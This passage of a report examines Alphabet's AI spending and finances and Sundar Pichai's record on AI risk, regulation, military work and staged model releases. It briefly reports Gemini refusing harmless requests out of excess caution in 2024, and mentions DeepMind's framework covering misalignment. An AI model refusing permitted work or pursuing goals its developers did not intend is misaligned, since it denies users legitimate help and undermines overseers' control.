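The yearly charge depends heavily on how long the servers are assumed to last. Until 2023 Alphabet assumed four years, which would make the charge almost $8 billion. If newer chips make today's servers uneconomic in less than six years, current profits are overstated.

Alphabet's depreciation reached $8.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 49% from a year earlier but still only a sixth of what the company spent on new equipment in the same quarter. Depreciation charges will grow much larger even if Pichai stops the expansion now.

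### Cash, shares and debt

Alphabet's free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus capital expenditure, was −$5.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Lake (2026) notes in *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI* that this was the first negative quarter in the company's more than 20 years as a public company. In the third quarter, operations brought in $42.3 billion, which was $9.1 billion less than capital expenditure.

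Free cash flow was negative partly because of heavy spending and partly because Alphabet had more money tied up in inventory, unpaid customer bills and similar items. These changes absorbed $17.4 billion, so cash from operations fell 13% even though operating profit rose 30%. Without them, free cash flow would have been positive, at about $8 billion. Over the previous twelve months it was still positive, at $19.7 billion, but down 73%.

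Alphabet has raised far more than it needed to fill these gaps. In June 2026 it announced an $84.8 billion share sale, including $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway. The money seems to be arriving in stages. Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the second quarter records $30.5 billion from ordinary shares and $19.1 billion from preferred shares, which pay a 6.25% dividend and later convert into ordinary ones. Alphabet had sold another $12.4 billion of stock by the end of September, bringing the total to about $62 billion.

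This reverses Alphabet's earlier policy. The company spent $28.3 billion buying back its own shares in the first half of 2025, but bought none in the first nine months of 2026. Dilution of existing shareholders has been modest so far, since the number of ordinary shares grew by only about 1% in the first half of 2026, before any preferred shares converted. Debt has grown faster, with long-term debt rising from $46.5 billion at the end of 2025 to $125.1 billion in September 2026. One of the company's bonds does not fall due until 2126.

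At the end of June, Alphabet held $242.5 billion in cash and marketable securities. It was raising money for the years ahead, and it has already promised much of it. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, lists the obligations in its October filing:

- $924.4 billion of purchase commitments, for chips, servers and electricity but also for video rights
- $130.5 billion of leases on data centres and energy that have not yet begun
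- $98.5 billion of guarantees and similar support for other companies' data centres and power equipment

Alphabet pays on the guarantees only if the tenants of those data centres can't, so the guarantees cost it little while demand for AI is strong. In a slump, though, tenants would default at the same time as Alphabet's own data centres were losing customers.

### The case for the spending

Google Cloud, which rents out computing power and sells AI services to other organisations, offers the best evidence that the spending is earning something. Its revenue rose 48% in the last quarter of 2025, 82% in the second quarter of 2026 and 103% in the third, to $30.7 billion. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) gives Cloud's operating profit as $11.1 billion, triple the figure a year earlier. Sales of TPU systems helped, but hardware revenue may be less steady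 than revenue from rented capacity.

Customers have also signed contracts that run for years. Alphabet's backlog, the contracted revenue it has not yet earned, was $567.7 billion in October, more than four times Cloud's current annual revenue. Some of those customers are not fully independent of Google. For example, the backlog includes a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google owns a minority stake. AI start-ups are also large customers, and they can honour long contracts only if they get enough money from sales or investors.

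Google says it could sell more computing capacity if it had it. Ashkenazi told analysts in July that the company was "still in a supply-constrained environment". It had agreed to rent GPUs from SpaceX for $920 million a month and planned to use more outside capacity until its own data centres were ready. Lake reports that at a Fortune conference in October, the magazine's editor-in-chief, Alyson Shontell, asked Porat about a report by Chris Wood, a strategist at the bank Jefferies, who had argued that the boom would most likely destroy a great deal of capital as cheaper Chinese models took customers. Porat called it "illogical" to think that a company short of capacity could not earn a return on it. But a shortage shows only that customers want the capacity at today's prices, and cheaper models could push prices down during the six years Google has to recover the cost of its servers.

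### The doubts

Search still earns most of the money, but its growth slowed from 19% in the first quarter of 2026 to 17% in the second and 12% in the third, when analysts had expected 15%. Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, said that exchange rates were the largest reason for the slowdown since the second quarter. He also mentioned differences between industries and AI Mode's lower earnings from advertising. Exchange rates can't explain all of it, because the number of clicks on Google's own ads doesn't depend on the dollar, and it grew by only 8% in the third quarter, compared with 11% over the first nine months. The number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years.

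Net income fell from $35.0 billion to $26.5 billion, mainly because of Alphabet's shareholdings rather than its AI spending. Alphabet lost $8.7 billion on them, after a gain of $10.7 billion a year before, and this swing of about $19 billion outweighed a large rise in operating profit. The same holdings had inflated net income in the second quarter, when Alphabet reported $112 billion. Thomas Monteiro, an analyst at Investing.com quoted by Wheatley, thought operating profit mattered more. It was $40.6 billion, slightly lower than in the previous quarter and below forecasts, and Monteiro expected depreciation to reduce it more from then on.

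Alphabet's shares fell by nearly 13% on 29 October, the day after the results. EconoTimes reports that this wiped out more than $500 billion of market value and was the shares' worst trading day in over 20 years. The fall shows how nervous investors had become, but it doesn't establish whether the data centres will be profitable, and several bad figures were released at the same time.

In November 2025 Pichai told the BBC that there were "elements of irrationality" in the AI boom and that no company, including Google, would be immune if the bubble burst. He compared the boom to the internet in the late 1990s, when investors put in too much money but were right about the technology. That comparison is less comforting for shareholders than for users, since many of the companies that overbuilt in the 1990s went bankrupt.

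Pichai's main argument for the spending, which he made on an earnings call in July 2024, was that the risk of investing too little was "dramatically greater" than the risk of investing too much. A company that builds too little may miss a change in computing, while one that builds too much can use the extra data centres for other services. This argument was strong in 2024, when Alphabet spent $52.5 billion and paid for it easily from its own cash, but it is weaker at $200 billion a year. Google's services, such as Search and YouTube, could use some surplus servers, but probably not a surplus on that scale before the machines wore out. Alphabet has also now signed contracts that make the spending harder to stop.

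## How has Pichai weighed speed against caution?

Pichai has asked governments to regulate AI since 2020, and he describes Google's approach as "bold and responsible". Until late 2022, the company favored caution with chatbots. After ChatGPT appeared, Google released AI products sooner and often fixed faults after users had found them. In autumn 2026, it restricted two new models to approved security teams for only 13 days each before opening them more widely.

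### What he has said about risk

At a televised MSNBC event in January 2018, Pichai called AI "more profound" than electricity or fire. He added that fire also kills people, and that humanity had to overcome its dangers to benefit from it. The comparison became his best-known remark on AI, and *Quote of the day by Google CEO Sundar Pichai* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) discussed it eight years later.

In a Financial Times article in January 2020, Pichai wrote that there was "no question" AI needed regulation and that only the approach was undecided. He mentioned deepfakes and abuses of facial recognition, and argued that companies could not just build a technology and let the market decide how it was used. He also wanted rules that weighed harms against benefits and built on existing law. This was an argument for fairly light regulation, made when the European Union was about to publish its first plans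 for AI legislation.

Pichai was using the phrase "bold and responsible" with his staff by December 2022, and he made it a theme of I/O in May 2023. James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, admitted at the event that there was "a natural tension" between boldness and responsibility. Later that month Pichai wrote in the Financial Times that the race to build AI responsibly mattered more than the race between companies. He added that AI was too important not to regulate, "and too important not to regulate well". The condition that AI be regulated well leaves Google free to oppose particular laws. In 2024 it opposed California's SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest models guard against catastrophic harm. In 2025 it signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI but warned that European rules could slow the technology down.

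His most direct comments on catastrophe came in June 2025, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked for his "p(doom)", the probability that AI destroys human civilisation. Pichai gave no number but said the underlying risk was "actually pretty high". He was optimistic because he thought a high risk would push all of humanity to work on reducing it. His optimism depends on the danger becoming obvious in time and on rival companies and governments responding together. His argument also gives no single company a reason to slow down first. Five months later he told the BBC that Google was moving fast because consumers demanded it, and that it had increased its spending on AI security in line with its spending on AI.

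In his New Delhi speech in February, *No technology has me dreaming bigger than AI*, Pichai (2026) said little about danger. Under "responsible" he covered access to computing, changes in jobs and SynthID, Google's tool for identifying AI-made content. He mentioned risks once, as something for governments to address.

When Hassabis stopped running DeepMind day to day in August, his message and Pichai's differed in emphasis. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) quotes Pichai: "We have to accelerate all this work". Hassabis, who believed that artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people at all kinds of tasks) was close, wrote that it was critical to "collectively get the next steps right". TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'* reports that he has also called for "urgent action" before it arrives. Manyika spoke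 most plainly for Google in October. According to Kanchwala's *'We Think This Technology Is Too Important Not to Regulate'* (2026), he told Bloomberg that existential risks deserved serious attention and that capabilities should not outrun risk management.

### Project Maven and the AI Principles

In 2017 Google joined Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to identify objects in drone footage. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter to Pichai in April 2018 arguing that Google "should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google Cloud, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019.

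Six days later Pichai published Google's AI Principles under his own name. Google would not design AI for weapons, for surveillance that broke international norms, for purposes that violated international law and human rights, or for anything likely to cause overall harm. It would continue to work with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. That October it dropped out of bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the Principles. It also lacked some necessary security certifications.

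The Principles were clearly Pichai's decision, but the evidence on Maven shows that employees forced the issue and Greene announced the withdrawal. Leaving Maven was also fairly cheap. Google expected the project to bring in $15 million a year, perhaps rising to $250 million, according to internal emails published by The Intercept, while Alphabet's revenue in 2018 was about $137 billion.

### Why LaMDA stayed inside Google

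Google had a capable chatbot well before OpenAI released one. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2023 that two of the chatbot's creators, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, had asked to give outside researchers access, add it to Google Assistant and release a public demo. Executives refused, saying it did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. When the two prepared to leave in 2021, Pichai asked them to stay and keep working on the chatbot, LaMDA, but did not promise to release it. They left and founded Character.AI. Pichai therefore knew about the disagreement and accepted the delay, even if he did not make each refusal himself.

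There is good evidence that quality was a real concern. Google researchers reported in early 2022 that LaMDA remained below human level on safety and on how often reliable sources supported its statements. Reputation also mattered. An employee asked at a staff meeting in December 2022 whether ChatGPT was a missed opportunity, and Dean replied that Google had more reputation to lose than a start-up and had to move more conservatively. Meta had just withdrawn Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days of criticism.

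Others suspected that Google was protecting its advertising revenue. Amr Awadallah, a former Google executive, told The New York Times that if Google gave a perfect answer to every query, nobody would click on the ads. Google did have that incentive, and running a language model also cost far more than an ordinary search. But Google also kept LaMDA out of the Assistant, where it had little advertising revenue to lose. Concern about Search revenue could have added to the delay without being its main cause.

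In October 2025, Pichai told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that Google would probably have launched its chatbot a few months later anyway, but that the product still had many problems and people would not have accepted it from Google. The AI Test Kitchen demos of 2022 fit this account. Bard is harder to reconcile with it, because Google opened Bard to the public less than four months after ChatGPT's release, using a smaller version of LaMDA, the same model used in the demos. The model could hardly have improved enough in that time to explain the decision to release it. Google had lowered its standard for release, and competition is the obvious reason.

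### The objections to Bard

The New York Times reported in January 2023 that Google planned to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept and create a "green lane" for faster safety reviews. Bloomberg described the consequences that April. One employee who tested Bard called it "a pathological liar". Another found that its advice on landing a plane would lead to a crash, and a third judged that its scuba diving answers could cause serious injury or death. Nearly 7,000 employees viewed a colleague's February message asking Google not to launch Bard.

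Bloomberg also reported that Jen Gennai, who led the team that applied the AI Principles, overruled her reviewers' finding that Bard was not ready. Gennai disputed this. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to a group of senior product, research and business leaders, who approved a limited, experimental launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

The testers were looking for failures, so their examples don't show how often an ordinary user would have encountered one. Still, their objections were specific, and Google launched Bard with warnings instead of waiting. On this evidence, a group of executives made the final decision, but Pichai had announced Bard himself and openly accepted the trade-off, writing to staff on the day it opened that "things will go wrong."

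### Two failures in 2024

In February 2024, users who asked Gemini for pictures of German soldiers in 1943 received images of Black and Asian people in Nazi-style uniforms. Prabhakar Raghavan, who then ran Search and several other products, said Google had tuned the model to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. He said the model had also become more cautious than intended and refused some harmless requests. A safeguard therefore caused the failure, but Brin blamed a lack of thorough testing, which suggests that haste also played a part.

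Pichai told employees in a memo that some of Gemini's responses had "offended our users and shown bias", and that "we got it wrong". He promised structural changes, a better launch process and more red-teaming, in which testers try to make a product fail. Hassabis expected Gemini to resume generating pictures of people within weeks, but the feature returned at the end of August, at first for paying users only. Pichai took responsibility for fixing the problem, but there is no sign that he had chosen the faulty tuning.

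AI Overviews gave bad answers within days of their American launch that May. One recommended putting glue on pizza, which came from an old Reddit joke, and another advised eating a small rock every day, which came from the satirical site The Onion. Reid explained that hardly anyone had previously asked how many rocks to eat, so the system found almost no serious material on the subject. Google made more than a dozen changes, which included limiting the use of satire and forum posts, showing fewer summaries for questions where they did not help, and tightening its rules for health questions.

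A year of testing with volunteers had not prevented these errors, perhaps because the wider public asked stranger questions. Reid ran the product, but Pichai announced the launch. Just before the errors spread, he told The Verge that hallucination, in which a model generates false information, was "still an unsolved problem", but he thought the answers were useful enough to release anyway.

### Military work returns

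On 4 February 2025 Google rewrote its AI Principles and removed the list of uses it would not pursue, which included weapons and surveillance. In the new version, Google promises human oversight and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". Hassabis and Manyika explained the change in a joint post. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that democracies should lead in the global competition over it, and that companies in those democracies should support national security.

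Human oversight and international law are real limits, but they leave much more to judgement than a ban on weapons did. Hassabis signed the post, although DeepMind's founders had insisted when they sold the company to Google in 2014 that nobody use its technology for military purposes. Pichai did not sign it, but he presumably approved the change, since Google was discarding a promise he had made in his own name.

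In December 2025 the Pentagon made Gemini the first model on GenAI.mil, a platform for its staff. In April 2026 hundreds of employees, many from DeepMind, asked Pichai in a letter to refuse classified military work. The Information reported the next day that Google had signed an agreement letting the Pentagon use its models on classified systems for "any lawful government purpose". According to that report, the contract stated that the models were not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gave Google no veto over lawful operations. In 2018 a similar letter to Pichai led Google to give up a contract.

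### The Frontier Safety Framework

Google's rules for its strongest models come mainly from DeepMind. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) set out the first version in May 2024. The framework defines Critical Capability Levels, points at which a model without added protections could cause severe harm, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon. DeepMind tests its models at intervals to detect when one is approaching such a level. It then plans to secure the model against theft and limit what users can do with it.

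When a model reaches a critical level, DeepMind writes a safety case, an argument with evidence that it has reduced the risk enough. ConductAtlas notes that an "appropriate corporate governance body" must approve the safety case before general release. It adds that DeepMind is still developing some of its monitoring tools, and that its security measures are fully effective only if the whole industry adopts them.

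Google DeepMind has repeatedly revised its *Frontier Safety Framework*. In February 2025, on the same day that Google dropped its weapons pledge, DeepMind recommended security levels for the framework's critical capabilities (Google DeepMind, 2025). In September it added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation (Google DeepMind, 2025). The current version, 3.1, also covers machine-learning research and misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

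*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes two main changes in the latest revision. Tracked Capability Levels now trigger assessment and protections while a risk is significant but not yet critical. DeepMind also raised its security standard for misuse risks to "Level 2+". This is the second of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND, with added measures against insiders and well-funded criminals or other groups. RAND designed only its top two levels to withstand the leading states' intelligence services, so a determined government might still be able to steal a model.

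### The late model card

A model card lets outsiders check some of this work. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without one, arguing that the release was experimental. In April, Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, quoted in Fortune (2025), said that Google had promised such reports to the Biden administration in 2023 and again under a G7 code in 2024. In its reply to the magazine, Google did not say whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model, although it had given the British institute earlier versions of Gemini.

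Google published a short model card on 16 April and added more detail later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, which accused Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments it made at the 2024 Seoul AI summit. Google told Time that it was honouring them, and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had examined Gemini 2.5.

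Google's answer addressed the testing better than it addressed the complaint about timing. Calling a model experimental is a weak excuse for publishing its documents late when the public can already use it. The delay also mattered for safety, since Google later disclosed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached a warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. DeepMind handled the model and its documents, and the evidence doesn't show that Pichai chose to publish late.

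### The White House accord

In May 2023, Pichai attended a White House meeting on responsible AI, to which the president and vice president had called the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI (The White House, 2023). He returned to the White House on 29 September 2026 to sign an accord for Google. The other signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord calls for internal controls and risk reviews, outside auditors and scrutiny by independent board members.

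At the ceremony for the White House AI safety accord, Pichai spoke of AI's "extraordinary benefits" and said, "We have to make sure we are addressing the risks." IANS's *Pichai backs White House AI safety accord* (2026) also reports that he compared the new processes to the financial controls of large companies. That comparison makes the accord sound stricter than it is. American law requires listed companies to maintain financial controls, and executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison, but the accord creates no regulator and no legally enforceable standards. President Trump called it "morally binding", and The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that he planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

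*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have agreed that by 31 December each will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board review by the same date. The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

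Pichai made this commitment himself, though at the president's request and alongside his main rivals. It falls well short of the regulation he asked for in 2020. But an auditor who can examine unreleased models could learn more than outsiders do from a model card, if Google gives that auditor enough access and publishes the findings.

### Argon and Carbon

Google (2026) says it checks for a wide range of risks before each launch and expands gradually across languages and regions. It went further with Gemini 4 and limited who could use the models at first, because a model that finds and repairs software flaws can also help attackers exploit them.

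*Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) announced the launch of the Fairwind Program for governments and trusted partners on 2 September. The rules in Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* allow an organisation to give access only to its own security teams and require it to track their use. These teams may analyse malware or simulate attacks only for defence and academic research.

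Google released Argon to approved Fairwind partners on 30 September and to a wider public on 13 October. It began releasing Carbon in the same two stages on 28 October. Carbon was much better than Argon at complex software work. TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026) cites Google's score of 54.8% on ExploitGym, a test of exploiting software flaws, with the model's guardrails switched off. Google also put Carbon through the US government's voluntary testing before release. The Decoder reported that Google DeepMind had agreed to such reviews earlier in the year, amid a debate about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

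*Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Google wanted to collect feedback and improve the guardrails, then release Gemini 4 Carbon widely "as soon as possible". Google released it to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 10 November, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026).

The 13 days gave defenders a head start, but a large organisation can easily need longer to repair old software. Google was also advertising its speed. Constantin (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*, quotes Google's statement that Carbon showed "the pace at which we're pushing the frontier forward". The public evidence shows Kavukcuoglu carrying out the plan and announcing both the restriction and its end. Pichai probably approved the plan, but the evidence does not establish which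 of them chose the 13 days.
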